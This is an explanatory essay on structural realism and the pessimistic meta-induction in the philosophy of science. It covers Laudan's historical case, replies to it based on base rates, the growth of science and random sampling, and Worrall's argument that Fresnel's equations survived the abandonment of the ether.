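# Structural realism and the pessimistic meta-induction

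## The question: what survives when a successful theory is replaced

Structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories get the structure of the unobservable world right, even when they are wrong about the things that have that structure. Structure here means the relations that a theory's equations express. The view is a response to the pessimistic meta-induction, the argument that we should doubt the truth of present theories because many successful theories of the past were false.

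The standard example is the theory of light that the French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed in the 1810s and 1820s. Fresnel took light to be a wave in the ether, a medium that he supposed to fill all of space. In 1818 he entered his account of diffraction, the bending of light around edges, for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, showed that Fresnel's account implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought that light consisted of particles, and he took this odd consequence as a refutation. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and saw the spot. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) remarks that if this does not count as empirical success, nothing does. Physicists later gave up the ether and treated light as a wave in the electromagnetic field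 of James Clerk Maxwell's theory.

### Success as evidence of truth

Scientific realism is the view that successful scientific theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they posit mostly exist. A realist thinks electrons exist in the same sense that chairs do. The best-known opponent of recent decades, Bas van Fraassen, grants that talk of electrons is meaningful and that we should take it literally. But he thinks it is rational to believe only that a good theory describes the observable world correctly, and to stay agnostic about the rest.

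The main argument for realism, the no-miracles argument, is that a theory's predictive success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Hilary Putnam (1975) used it against the positivists, who tied a theory's content to what people can observe. Calculations about electrons and DNA molecules give correct predictions, as one would expect if these things exist and behave roughly as the theories describe. If they don't exist, the positivist cannot explain this success. Putnam applied the same reasoning to successive theories. Newton's laws of gravitation can be derived as a limiting case of Einstein's, which makes sense if both men were describing the same thing, Einstein more accurately. The fit between their laws has no explanation if there is nothing there to describe.

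The argument has little force unless "success" is defined more narrowly. John Worrall, who brought structural realism into the current debate in 1989, counts only novel predictions as support, meaning correct predictions of a kind of phenomenon that the theorist did not use in building the theory. He sets this restriction because it is easy to make a theory fit known facts. An astronomer who may add as many circles as he likes to a planet's path can match any record of its past positions, so the match is no evidence that the circles exist. A prediction can be novel in this sense even if the phenomenon has already been observed. Giacomo Maraldi had described a bright spot in a disc's shadow in 1723, but Fresnel did not use the observation in building his theory, so the spot still counts in his favour. Other realists accept the restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's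 *Structural Realism* (2007), Alan Musgrave thinks that no other version of the no-miracles argument has a chance of working.

Even with the restriction, the argument has a gap, which Colin Howson, Peter Lipton, and P.D. Magnus with Craig Callender have all pointed out. To conclude that a successful theory is probably true, one has to know how common true theories are among the candidates. Suppose, with invented figures, that one candidate in a thousand is approximately true, that every true one succeeds, and that one false one in a hundred succeeds by luck. A thousand candidates then yield one true success and about ten false ones, so a successful theory has roughly a 9% chance of being true. If the test is instead a novel prediction, which only one false theory in a hundred thousand would pass, the chance rises to 99%. Novelty therefore matters a great deal, but both results depend on the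 proportion of candidates that are true, which nobody knows. Magnus and Callender conclude that philosophers should stop defending or attacking science wholesale and should look at theories one at a time.

### Reference and approximate truth

Reference is the relation between a term and the real thing it picks out. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom is a good test case because nothing exactly fits its description of an electron. It has electrons travelling on definite orbits, which they do not do in later quantum mechanics. Putnam thinks Bohr's word "electron" still referred, because there are particles with the charge and mass that Bohr gave to electrons, and they cause the effects he used electrons to explain, such as the current in a wire. Under Putnam's Principle of Benefit of the Doubt, we assume that a speaker would accept a reasonable correction to a mistaken description. Bohr went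 on using the word in the 1930s without comment. The principle does not make "phlogiston" refer. This was eighteenth-century chemists' name for the substance they thought burning bodies gave off, and no reasonable correction turns their description into one of something chemists now recognise.

Whether a discarded theory's terms referred to anything depends largely on how charitable a rule for reference we use. Paul Feyerabend, as Putnam reads him, treated a theory's description of a thing as a definition of it. On that view Bohr's "electron" referred to nothing, just as "phlogiston" did, and nearly every change of theory eliminates the old theory's objects. The causal theory of reference is much more charitable, since it holds that a term refers to whatever causes the effects that led people to introduce it. C.L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg used it in 1982 to argue that "ether" had referred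 to whatever causes the phenomena of light. Laudan replied that this makes reference trivial, because the effects always have some cause. He seems right, since a theory of reference on which Fresnel could not have failed to refer doesn't help us decide whether he got anything right about what there is.

Approximate truth is harder to define. The usual example is Newton's theory of gravitation, which is false but accounts for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit to within about 43 seconds of arc per century. Realists need more than this numerical accuracy, because they claim that the theory is also nearly right about what it posits to explain the observations. Newton posited a force acting at a distance, and Einstein replaced it with curved space-time. Whether Newton was nearly right about gravity depends on which parts of his theory one counts, and philosophers have no agreed definition that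 settles it. Most parties do accept Laudan's point that no realist would call a theory approximately true if its central terms referred to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, genetics would not be approximately true, however good its predictions.

### Predictions, structure and ontology

When one theory replaces another, three sorts of thing might carry over. The first is the old theory's observable predictions, such as the bright spot. The second is its structure, meaning the relations among things, usually as equations state them, apart from what the related things are. The third is its ontology, meaning the things and kinds of thing it posits and the categories into which it sorts them. People who agree that "science is cumulative" often have different items in mind, and some of these can survive when others don't.

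A new theory can keep an old one's correct predictions without keeping its structure, a point Putnam takes from Richard Boyd, a fellow realist. A theory that improves on an old one must imply those predictions, but it is not logically required to make the old laws approximately true, and doing so is often the hardest way to get the predictions. Physicists usually do it anyway. Boyd's explanation is that they believe the terms of a mature science typically refer and its laws are typically approximately true. Someone who believes this will consider only new theories that contain the old laws as a limiting case, which shortens the search. Putnam credits this habit with the discoveries of Neptune and the positron.

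A sceptic can object that if physicists only consider successors that preserve the old equations, the equations survive partly because of that choice. This is a fair point, so survival alone proves little. But we still need to explain why such a restrictive policy keeps producing theories that predict new things.

A theory's structure can also survive when scientists abandon the entity it described. Fresnel's equations for the brightness of reflected light are still used, although physicists no longer believe in his ether. An entity can likewise survive a change in structure. John Dalton, who developed an atomic theory of chemistry in the early nineteenth century, thought that water combined one atom of hydrogen with one of oxygen. Chemists later corrected the ratio but retained atoms in their theory.

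Chemists who believed in phlogiston held that burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (their turning to powder when heated in air) were the same kind of process, and that smelting ore was the reverse. Antoine Lavoisier rejected phlogiston, which had been the reason for this grouping, and explained burning by oxygen, but he kept the grouping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as continuity of structure, although what lasted was a set of categories rather than an equation. So "ontology" covers both the entities a theory posits and the categories it uses, and one can survive without the other.

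These distinctions also separate the main positions. Van Fraassen asks for belief only in a theory's predictions. A structural realist like Worrall also believes in its structure, and a standard realist believes in its entities as well.

### From Poincaré to Worrall

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the debate to 1890s Paris, where it was known as the "bankruptcy of science". Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that posterity would look on some of the learning of his day much as his contemporaries looked on medieval scholasticism. Two years later, the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt. Scientists' replies anticipated nearly every later position. The chemist Marcelin Berthelot, for example, said that science had only ever promised general relations among observed facts, and had delivered them.

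In 1900, the mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré told a congress of physicists that the public saw "ruins accumulated on ruins" in the history of science, but he denied that the ruins were worthless. He argued that the true relations between things, which a theory's equations express, survive. The things themselves stay hidden, and the names physicists give them are replaceable images. His main example was Fresnel's theory of light. In 1906, Pierre Duhem divided a theory into a representative part, made up of its empirical laws and mathematics, and an explanatory part about hidden causes. His histories of optics and mechanics were meant to show that the representative part passes from theory to theory while the explanations are discarded. He took novel predictions as a sign that a theory's classification of the phenomena matches real relations among things.

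Ludwig Boltzmann, who defended atoms when many physicists thought them a convenient fiction, objected to deciding beforehand that only relations can last. He argued, in effect, that if the record of abandoned theories counts against atoms, it also counts against equations, unless the equations have in fact lasted, so one should look at what has lasted. Within about a decade, Albert Einstein's theory of Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid) and Jean Perrin's measurements had persuaded most doubters that atoms exist. Anyone who holds that only relations are knowable has to address how an unobservable entity came to be accepted as fact.

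The argument came back in the 1970s, when Putnam stated the worry in terms of reference. If the entities of each generation's science keep turning out not to exist, it becomes compelling to infer that no theoretical term in use today refers either. Putnam wanted a theory of reference that would block this inference. In 1976 Mary Hesse gave the pessimist the principle of "no privilege", the idea that present theories are as open to radical change as past ones were. In 1981 Laudan set out the historical case against realism in detail, listing a dozen successful theories whose central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing. In 1989 Worrall accepted the force of both the no-miracles argument and the historical record, and returned to Poincaré for a way to accommodate both.

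### Learners other than scientists

The question applies not only to scientific communities but to anything that predicts part of the world from an internal model and revises the model as evidence comes in, such as a child learning about animals or a neural network in training. Such a learner goes through theory changes of its own, and one can ask whether its later models keep the predictions, relations or categories of the earlier ones. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell treat an old and a new theory as the models of two agents, and ask when the agent with the old theory can be sure that its terms will still translate into the new one.

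Their work is part of a larger conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It is the claim that many kinds of mind in the same world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. The proposed reason is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, and human concepts typically summarize that information.

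Wentworth adds that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does, which amounts to a no-miracles argument for concepts. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he gives trees as an example of a category that survived a change of theory. When people looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, they did not decide that what they had been calling trees were something else. One reader there objected that the strong form of the hypothesis implies a single natural theory for each phenomenon, while science keeps producing rival schools. Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories pose a difficulty for that strong form, since both described light successfully but differed about what was waving.

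## Laudan's case against convergence on the truth

Putnam and Boyd defended realism as though it were a scientific hypothesis: it explains why science succeeds, so the success of science confirms it. Laudan took them at their word and tested the hypothesis against the history of science. The position he tested, which he called convergent epistemological realism, has five theses:

- R1: Theories in the mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer theories are closer to the truth than older ones about the same domain.
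- R2: The terms in these theories, including those for unobservable things, genuinely refer.
- R3: Each new theory preserves the theoretical relations and apparent referents of its predecessor, so that the old theory is a limiting case of the new one.
- R4: An acceptable new theory explains why its predecessor succeeded, as far as it did succeed.
- R5: R1 to R4 imply that mature theories should succeed, and they are the best explanation of that success, or the only one. The success of science therefore confirms realism.

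Laudan concedes that probably no realist holds all five, though he thinks the combination comes close to the views of Putnam, Boyd and W.H. Newton-Smith. He counts a theory as successful if it explains a good range of things and its predictions are mostly right. He deliberately keeps this standard loose because realists want to explain why science in general works, and most of science would not count as working on a very demanding standard.

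Laudan mainly attacks two claims about reference. The first is that reference explains success, so a theory whose central terms pick out real things will tend to work. The second is that success warrants belief in reference, so we may infer from a theory's success that its central terms pick out real things. The realist needs both claims. If most theories about real things failed, the existence of atoms would not explain why one theory of atoms did well.

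### Theories about real things that failed

Three theories show that a theory can refer, by Putnam's charitable standard, and still be unsuccessful. Eighteenth-century chemists had an atomic theory, and atoms exist, but the theory was so unsuccessful that most of them gave it up for a chemistry of "elective affinities", which described how readily substances combine and stayed closer to what chemists could observe. William Prout's hypothesis that the atoms of heavy elements consist of hydrogen atoms faced repeated apparent refutations through most of the nineteenth century. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years, until geologists adopted a heavily modified version in the 1960s.

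Laudan thinks we should expect such cases. A chemist can be right that there are atoms and wrong about nearly everything atoms do. People speculated about atoms for two thousand years before anyone had an atomic theory that worked, and many wave theories of light failed before the 1820s.

A realist could reply that truth, rather than reference alone, explains success, and that reference matters because a theory can't be approximately true without it. Laudan answers that nobody has shown that approximately true theories will succeed. Suppose we follow Karl Popper and call a theory approximately true if it has far more true consequences than false ones. The few consequences that scientists have tested could still all be false. Laudan doesn't rule out a better definition that would link approximate truth to success, but he denies that realists have one.

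These failures are not much of a problem for a realist who drops the claim that reference is enough for success. The realist infers truth from success, and that inference can be good even if many theories about real things fail. It is weakened only if theories about unreal things often succeed.

### Theories that succeeded without referring

Laudan's best evidence comes from the ethers and "subtle fluids" of the 1830s and 1840s. Physicists used an electrical fluid to explain why oppositely charged bodies attract each other and how the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, works. They used caloric, a fluid of heat, to explain how heat spreads. The optical ether helped explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarization, and Fresnel's version led to the prediction of the bright spot. Maxwell remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in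 natural philosophy. The atomic theories of the same period, which did refer, were a "dismal failure" by comparison.

He then gives a longer list of theories that were once successful and whose central terms, by present lights, refer to nothing:

- the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy
- the humoral theory of medicine, which traced illness to an imbalance of bodily fluids
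- the effluvial theory of static electricity, on which charged bodies give off a fine material
- catastrophist geology, with its worldwide flood
- the phlogiston theory of chemistry
- the caloric theory of heat
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital force theories in physiology, which gave living bodies a force that other matter lacks
- the electromagnetic ether
- the optical ether
- the theory of circular inertia, on which undisturbed motion continues in a circle
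- theories of spontaneous generation, on which living things arise from non-living matter

Laudan says he could extend the list ad nauseam, and that for every highly successful past theory that we now think referred, one could find half a dozen successful ones that we now think did not. This six-to-one ratio has become famous, but he introduces it with "I daresay" and offers no count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks where the ratio comes from and how one should count theories. The ether, for example, could count as one theory or as one for each physicist who had a version of it.

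Some of Laudan's other cases don't depend on whether a theory's terms refer. Between 1920 and 1960, structural geology was successful, and the continents it described are real, but geologists thought continents never move sideways. Chemists in the 1920s had successful theories that treated the atomic nucleus as uniform throughout. Laudan doubts that anyone would call such assumptions nearly true.

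A realist might claim instead that only some of a successful theory's central terms refer. Laudan thinks this gives up too much. Realists such as Boyd had argued that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including the parts about unobservable things. If tests support only some parts, the deepest parts may be the untested ones. The weaker claim also removes the reason for R3, because there is no point in requiring new theories to keep the old referents if some old terms never referred. Later realists mostly accepted these consequences.

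Laudan also denies that science has converged in the way R3 requires. For an old theory to be a limiting case of a new one, every quantity in the old theory must also occur in the new one, with nearly the same value under suitable conditions. Some laws of classical mechanics meet this requirement within special relativity, at speeds much lower than that of light. But classical physics also made claims about the density and compressibility of the ether, quantities that do not occur in special relativity because it has no ether. He does not find that scientists demanded this kind of continuity, either. As far as he knows, nobody criticized the wave theory of light for failing to keep the mechanisms of the particle theory.

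### An induction, a reductio or a set of counterexamples

Philosophers disagree about what argument the list supports. Many treat it as an induction:

1. Most successful theories of the past were false.
2. Present successful theories are like past ones in whatever determines whether a successful theory is true.
3. So most present successful theories are probably false.

One problem with this is that we rely on present science to say that past theories were false, and then conclude that present science is probably false too. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* credits the point to Jarrett Leplin. The pessimist can avoid it by assuming the truth of present theories only for the sake of argument. Stathis Psillos, a realist, reconstructs Laudan in this way, as a kind of reductio:

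1. Suppose that present successful theories are approximately true.
2. Then many past theories were not, because they posited things and mechanisms that present theories reject.
3. Those past theories were successful all the same.
4. So success is not a reliable sign of approximate truth, and we have lost our reason for believing the supposition.

This conclusion is weaker than the induction's, because it removes a reason to think that present theories are true but does not imply that they are false.

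Timothy Lyons prefers a plain argument from counterexamples, and K. Brad Wray reads Laudan as giving one:

1. If success implied truth, no successful theory would be false.
2. Some successful theories are false.
3. So success does not imply truth.

This argument is valid, and hardly anyone would deny its premises. But a single counterexample would be enough, so the list of twelve and the history would be unnecessary. The argument also doesn't count against most realists. As Moti Mizrahi, a critic of the pessimists, points out, they think only that success is good evidence of truth, not proof of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this link to the one between being a bird and flying, which isn't refuted by the fact that kiwis can't fly.

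Laudan's text gives little support to the pessimistic induction, although that is the best-known version of his argument. He concludes that a theory's success "is no warrant" for the claim that all or most of its central terms refer. He never concludes that present theories are false, and comes closest when he says that a future generation may find that many of our central terms don't refer, and that realists shouldn't rule this out in advance. He ends by saying that nothing in the paper refutes the possibility of a realist theory of scientific knowledge.

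Laudan's text best fits an argument from counterexamples in which the number of counterexamples matters. He attacks the thesis that a successful theory is *probably* approximately true, and one exception can't refute a claim about what is probable. This is why he needs the six-to-one ratio, and why he writes that cases "of this kind and this frequency" should worry realists. On this reading, his argument is close to Psillos's reconstruction of it.

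### Theories that nobody has thought of

In 2006 Kyle Stanford offered a different induction, about scientists instead of theories. In outline:

1. Scientists in the past often accepted the best theory they could think of, while failing to think of others that their evidence supported equally well.
2. Later scientists thought of some of these alternatives and accepted them.
3. Present scientists are probably in the same position.
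4. So there are probably alternatives to present theories that nobody has conceived, that the evidence supports at least as well, and that will replace them.

In 1700, for example, the known motions of the planets fitted general relativity as well as they fitted Newton's theory of gravity, but nobody could compare the two theories because nobody had thought of curved space-time.

This argument has the advantage of explaining why a successful theory might be false. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats its rivals, but beating them is a poor guide to truth if the true theory was never among the candidates. The argument also doesn't require knowing the ratio of false successful theories to true ones.

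The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kyle Stanford's argument has little force without the older pessimistic meta-induction. If the theories that replaced past ones kept most of what made those theories work, the unconceived successors of present theories may do the same, and then they aren't such radical rivals. This seems right, because Stanford gives us good reason to expect successors, but we can only judge how much they will overturn by looking at the history of particular theories.

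### Base rates

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that Laudan's conclusion wouldn't follow even if all his examples were correct, because most successful theories can be false even when success is a good test of truth.

Suppose that, among 1,000 theories, every true one succeeds but only 10% of the false ones do. The share of successful theories that are true then depends on the proportion of all 1,000 that are true, which statisticians call the base rate.

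| True theories among the 1,000 | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 100 (10%) | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 (1%) | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The test is equally good in every row. If about 1.6% of theories were true, successful false theories would outnumber successful true ones by six to one, which is Laudan's ratio. So his ratio, even if accurate, may show only that true theories used to be rare. If true theories are common now, most of today's successful theories are true.

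The realist can't infer from success alone that true theories are common now, since the no-miracles argument also depends on the base rate, as Howson and others pointed out. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, accuse both sides of neglecting it. Lewis's objection works much better against someone who concludes that present theories are false than against Laudan, who wanted to show that their success doesn't entitle us to call them true. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, defends the pessimist along these lines by returning to the argument's original purpose.

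The pessimist's argument is also incomplete. To show that success is a bad test of truth, the pessimist needs to know how many false theories failed as well as how many succeeded, and a list of past successes doesn't include the failures. Twelve successful false theories would be a serious problem for the test if there had been twenty false theories in all, but not if there had been twenty thousand.

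Some realists reject the whole calculation. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, points out that it treats a theory as a random draw from a population, an assumption she thinks we can't make for the no-miracles argument. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) makes the related point that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. Both points are reasonable, but if we can't treat theories as random draws, Lewis's diagnosis of Laudan is also in doubt, since it compares theories to a population that takes a test. The pessimist can also ask what makes a theory well established. If the answer is its success, we are back to asking whether success indicates truth. If it is something more, such as independent lines of evidence for the same entity, the realist has to make the case theory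 by theory.

### The growth of science

Another reply is that the theories on Laudan's list are too old to be good evidence about present ones. In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach measures the amount of scientific work by the number of journal articles. For three centuries the yearly number has doubled every 15 to 22 years. With steady doubling, the share of all work that falls within the last *n* doublings is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If the doubling time is 20 years, there are two doublings between 1970 and 2010, so three quarters of all articles published by 2010 appeared in those four decades.

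Direct counts of articles give similar results. Scientists published about 2 million articles between 1600 and 1900, another million by 1915, and 60 to 80 million in total by 2010. At least 95% of all scientific work therefore dates from after 1915 and at least 80% from after 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list during the first 5% of all scientific work, more than a century before Fahrbach wrote.

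Fahrbach then looks at the last 50 to 80 years and finds almost no changes among the most successful theories. His examples include the theory of evolution, the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease, and the equivalence of mass and energy. Where a theory on Laudan's list has a clear replacement, he finds that the replacement has also been stable for decades. He grants that less successful research is less stable. Of 49 highly cited clinical studies reporting that a treatment worked, later studies contradicted 16% and found weaker effects for another 16%.

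The argument depends on a link between the amount of scientific work and the success of the best theories, since an old theory's failure matters less only if scientists have tested present theories much harder. Fahrbach says that he assumes this link and leaves the proof to later work. Florian Müller doubts that the link is strong, because results get harder to obtain as a science advances, so a tenfold increase in articles may bring far less than a tenfold increase in testing.

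Wray's objection is more serious. Under steady exponential growth, the share of all scientific work done in recent decades is the same at every date. If the amount of work doubles every 20 years, a physicist in 1890 could also have said that three quarters of it came from the past four decades, and that the best theories, including that of the electromagnetic ether, had survived those decades intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the physicist of 1890 and the physicist of today aren't equally justified in saying this, because present theories have better evidence. It would be strange if general relativity were as likely to be abandoned as the crystalline spheres. That is fair, but the argument then rests on the evidence for general relativity, and the growth figures add little to it.

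Fahrbach's examples also vary a good deal in how fundamental they are. Scientists will almost certainly never give up the claims that sound consists of air waves, that the brain is a net of neurons and that there are billions of galaxies. But these claims are not about the ultimate constituents of the world, whereas several of Laudan's best cases are. Someone in 1890 who said that light consists of waves in *something* was much less likely to be wrong than someone who said what that something was.

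### Random samples

Laudan chose his examples to make a point, so we can't use them to estimate how often successful theories turn out false. Mizrahi proposed drawing theories at random instead. In 2013 he sampled 40 of 124 instances of the word "theory" in various sources, and found that scientists accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were still debating 12%. Wray called this work preliminary, and Mizrahi tried again on a larger scale.

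In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of modern science for words such as "theory" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and drew 40 at random. He classed 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and 5 as debated, among them superstrings and the multiverse. He also took 50 search results from journal articles in the life sciences and 50 from physics, nearly all published since the early 1980s. The life science results mentioned 32 current posits and the physics results 42, which he compares with the 12 abandoned ones on Laudan's list. He concludes that the graveyard of abandoned theories may be "no more than a small plot".

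The samples don't support this. A modern dictionary of chemistry mostly covers things that modern chemists believe exist, and recent articles are even less likely to discuss abandoned posits such as phlogiston. To find out how often accepted theories are later rejected, one would have to sample theories from the reference works of, say, 1800 or 1850 and count how many are still accepted. Comparing the number of current posits in a sample with the length of Laudan's list is also meaningless, because Laudan chose to stop at twelve.

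The sorting has problems too. Many of the accepted entries, such as "ion pair" and "ionization energy", are not theories with a record of success to explain. The multiverse is classed as debated in the dictionary sample but as a current posit in the physics sample. Even if the sorting is accepted, 3 abandoned entries out of 40 is compatible with a true abandonment rate from about 2% to 20%. Fahrbach points out that 20% could be enough for a pessimist, because if a fifth of successful theories fail and we can't tell which, we have a reason to withhold belief from each of them.

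Still, Mizrahi is right that nobody has good evidence that *most* successful theories were false. Laudan guessed at his ratio, and he did not choose the theories on his list at random.

### What a stricter standard leaves on the list

The most common realist reply is to raise the standard of success. The humoral theory of medicine, for example, made hardly any precise predictions, so nobody today is much troubled by it as a counterexample. If we count only theories in mature sciences that made correct novel predictions, we should be able to exclude most of Laudan's list.

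Laudan had already considered the restriction to mature science, and he objects that realists often define a mature science as one in which new theories keep the old ones as limiting cases. That makes R3 true by definition, so no historical evidence could count against it. The restriction also leaves the success of immature sciences unexplained, although realism was meant to explain success. It doesn't exclude ether theories either, since Putnam himself says that physics is mature if any science is.

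Requiring novel predictions is a better filter because it doesn't build the realist's conclusion into the definition. Two later lists, by Lyons in 2002 and Peter Vickers in 2013, help show which of Laudan's examples pass it. They collect theories that scientists used to derive impressive predictions and that now look false, 13 on Lyons's list and 20 on Vickers's. Only four of Laudan's twelve appear on either list: phlogiston, caloric, the optical ether and, on Lyons's list alone, the electromagnetic ether. The other eight may have made some novel prediction that Lyons and Vickers missed or thought too minor, but both men were looking for such cases.

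So the filter removes about two thirds of Laudan's examples, but the same two lists also supply new ones. William Rankine obtained results in thermodynamics from a theory that matter contains tiny vortices. Bohr correctly predicted spectral lines of ionized helium, and Arnold Sommerfeld predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum. Both assumed that electrons follow definite orbits, an idea physicists later gave up. On Putnam's account Bohr's "electron" referred, so the electron cases, unlike the ether, count against the approximate truth of successful theories but not against the existence of what those theories posit.

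With so few cases left, the pessimist can no longer claim that most successful theories fail to refer. But realists said that a false theory's success in novel prediction would be a miracle, so they have to explain even a few such cases. The optical ether is the hardest case to dismiss, because it belonged to mature physics and led to the prediction of the bright spot. Realists who accept this have to find something else in the theory that was right. Some point to the equations, and others to whichever assumptions produced the prediction, a method Kyle Stanford thinks depends on hindsight. Laudan had anticipated the appeal to equations. He thought only "closet positivists" would be content with keeping a theory's mathematics, because a genuine realist claims above all that its ontology was approximately true.

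## Worrall's reply: the equations survive

Worrall accepted much of Laudan's history. Physicists did abandon the elastic ether, and what they kept of Fresnel's theory was largely its mathematics. But he denied that being content with this makes someone a closet positivist. In *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989), he argued that the surviving equations describe real relations among unobservable things. Believing in those relations means believing much more than that the theory fits the observations.

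### Three positions that Worrall rejected

Worrall thought that each of the existing positions failed to accommodate either the no-miracles argument or the record of abandoned theories.

An instrumentalist treats a theory as a device for ordering and predicting observations, and doesn't believe what it implies about unobservable things. This view can accommodate the history of science, since Fresnel's predictions held up after physicists abandoned his ether, but it has trouble explaining how his theory predicted the bright spot. If the theory were only a summary of the facts he had used to build it, there would be no reason to expect it to be right about a fact he hadn't used. Worrall makes the same objection to van Fraassen's more cautious view.

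Karl Popper's conjectural realism holds that theories are real attempts to describe the world and may be true, but that no number of successful tests gives us a reason to think so. This also fits the history, because a conjectural realist expects theories to be overthrown. Worrall objects that the view gives no weight to the no-miracles argument. If passing a severe test is no sign that a theory is even partly right about unobservable things, Popper can't explain the successful prediction of the bright spot any better than the instrumentalist can.

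The third position is that Fresnel was "really" describing the electromagnetic field, as Hardin and Rosenberg's charitable rule for reference implies. Worrall thinks this is far-fetched. Fresnel's ether was an elastic solid, whose parts were displaced when light passed and pulled back by neighbouring parts. The modern field has no moving parts and isn't even approximately an elastic solid in any clear sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more sympathetic to the comparison, because the ether and the field both fill all of space and explain optical phenomena, and they have more in common than modern atoms have with the indivisible particles of antiquity. But it agrees with Worrall that reference is the wrong thing to argue about. For example, physicists still use the word "energy", although classical and quantum physics give very different accounts of the world it applies to.

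### Right about structure, wrong about nature

Worrall holds that Fresnel was completely wrong about what light is but right about its structure. Disturbances in the electromagnetic field obey the same mathematical laws that Fresnel gave for disturbances in the ether. Worrall describes the continuity between the two theories as "one of form or structure, not of content".

This is epistemic structural realism, the view that we can know the structure of the unobservable world but not the nature of what has that structure. (Ontic structural realists such as James Ladyman and Steven French go further and hold that structure is what fundamentally exists.) On the epistemic view, the success of Fresnel's theory is no miracle because the theory had the right structure. Nor does the loss of the ether surprise structural realists, who never claimed to know what light consists of. They likewise advise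 us to believe that the equations of present physics describe real relations, at least approximately, but not to trust its account of what stands in those relations.

Worrall credits the idea to Poincaré, who wrote in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that Fresnel aimed to predict optical phenomena, not to find out whether there is an ether made of atoms. Poincaré added that Fresnel's differential equations were as true after Maxwell as before. Massimi (2010) argues in *Structural Realism: a neo-Kantian perspective* that Poincaré's view nonetheless differed from Worrall's. Poincaré explained the continuity by two principles that both theories obey, the conservation of energy and the principle of least action, which says that nature keeps a certain quantity as small as possible. He regarded such principles as useful conventions that no experiment could confirm or refute. On this reading, he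 wasn't proposing that realists replace the ether with the equations in their account of what theories describe.

Massimi also notes that Pierre-Simon Laplace's particle theory of light, which Fresnel's wave theory displaced, rested on the principle of least action too. The particle theory required light to travel faster in glass than in air and the wave theory required it to travel slower, but each satisfied its own version of the principle. So if two theories share only a principle this general, we have little reason to think that either is right. Worrall's case depends on much more specific equations.

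### Fresnel's equations in both theories

When light passes from air into glass, some of it reflects at the surface and the rest bends as it enters. Call the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular to the surface *i*, and the angle of the ray inside the glass *r*. Snell's law relates them: sin *i* = *n* sin *r*, where *n* is the refractive index of the glass. The amplitude of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the amplitude of the incoming wave, depends on how the light is polarised, meaning the direction in which it oscillates. Fresnel's equations are:

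- for oscillation parallel to the surface: *R*₁ = −sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)
- for oscillation in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays: *R*₂ = tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*)

The minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down relative to the incoming one. The sign of the second formula depends on a convention. Neither sign affects the brightness, which is the square of the amplitude.

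Fresnel and later physicists gave the quantities in these formulas quite different meanings:

| | Fresnel | Maxwell's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | how far, or how fast, the ether moves | the strength of the electric field |
| First condition at the surface | the ether in the air and the ether in the glass don't slip past each other | the electric field along the surface is the same on both sides |
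| Second condition at the surface | the energy that arrives equals the energy that leaves | the magnetic field along the surface is the same on both sides |
| What makes glass different from air | the ether in it is denser but equally stiff | its electrical response is stronger but its magnetic response is practically the same |

The derivation is short for the first polarisation. Let the incoming wave have amplitude 1, the reflected wave *R* and the wave in the glass *T*. Fresnel's no-slip condition gives

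1 + *R* = *T*.

The energy that a wave carries depends on the density of the ether, the speed of the wave, the square of its amplitude and the width of the beam. If the ether is equally stiff in both materials, conservation of energy gives

(1 − *R*²) cos *i* = *n* *T*² cos *r*.

Dividing the second equation by the first leaves

(1 − *R*) cos *i* = *n* *T* cos *r*.

In Maxwell's theory, the condition on the electric field is again 1 + *R* = *T*. The ratio of a light wave's magnetic field to its electric field is *n* times as large in glass as in air, so the condition on the magnetic field is (1 − *R*) cos *i* = *n* *T* cos *r*. These are the same two equations, and with Snell's law they give Fresnel's first formula. The second polarisation works in the same way.

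Since the formulas are the same, a physicist who believes in the ether and one who doesn't will calculate the same reflections. For light that hits glass with a refractive index of 1.5 head-on, both formulas give an amplitude of size (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) = 0.2, so 4% of the light reflects. At 45 degrees, the ray inside the glass is at 28.1 degrees by Snell's law. The first formula then gives an amplitude of 0.303 and a reflection of about 9.2%, while the second gives 0.092 and about 0.85%. At 56.3 degrees the second formula gives zero, so the reflected light has only the first polarisation.

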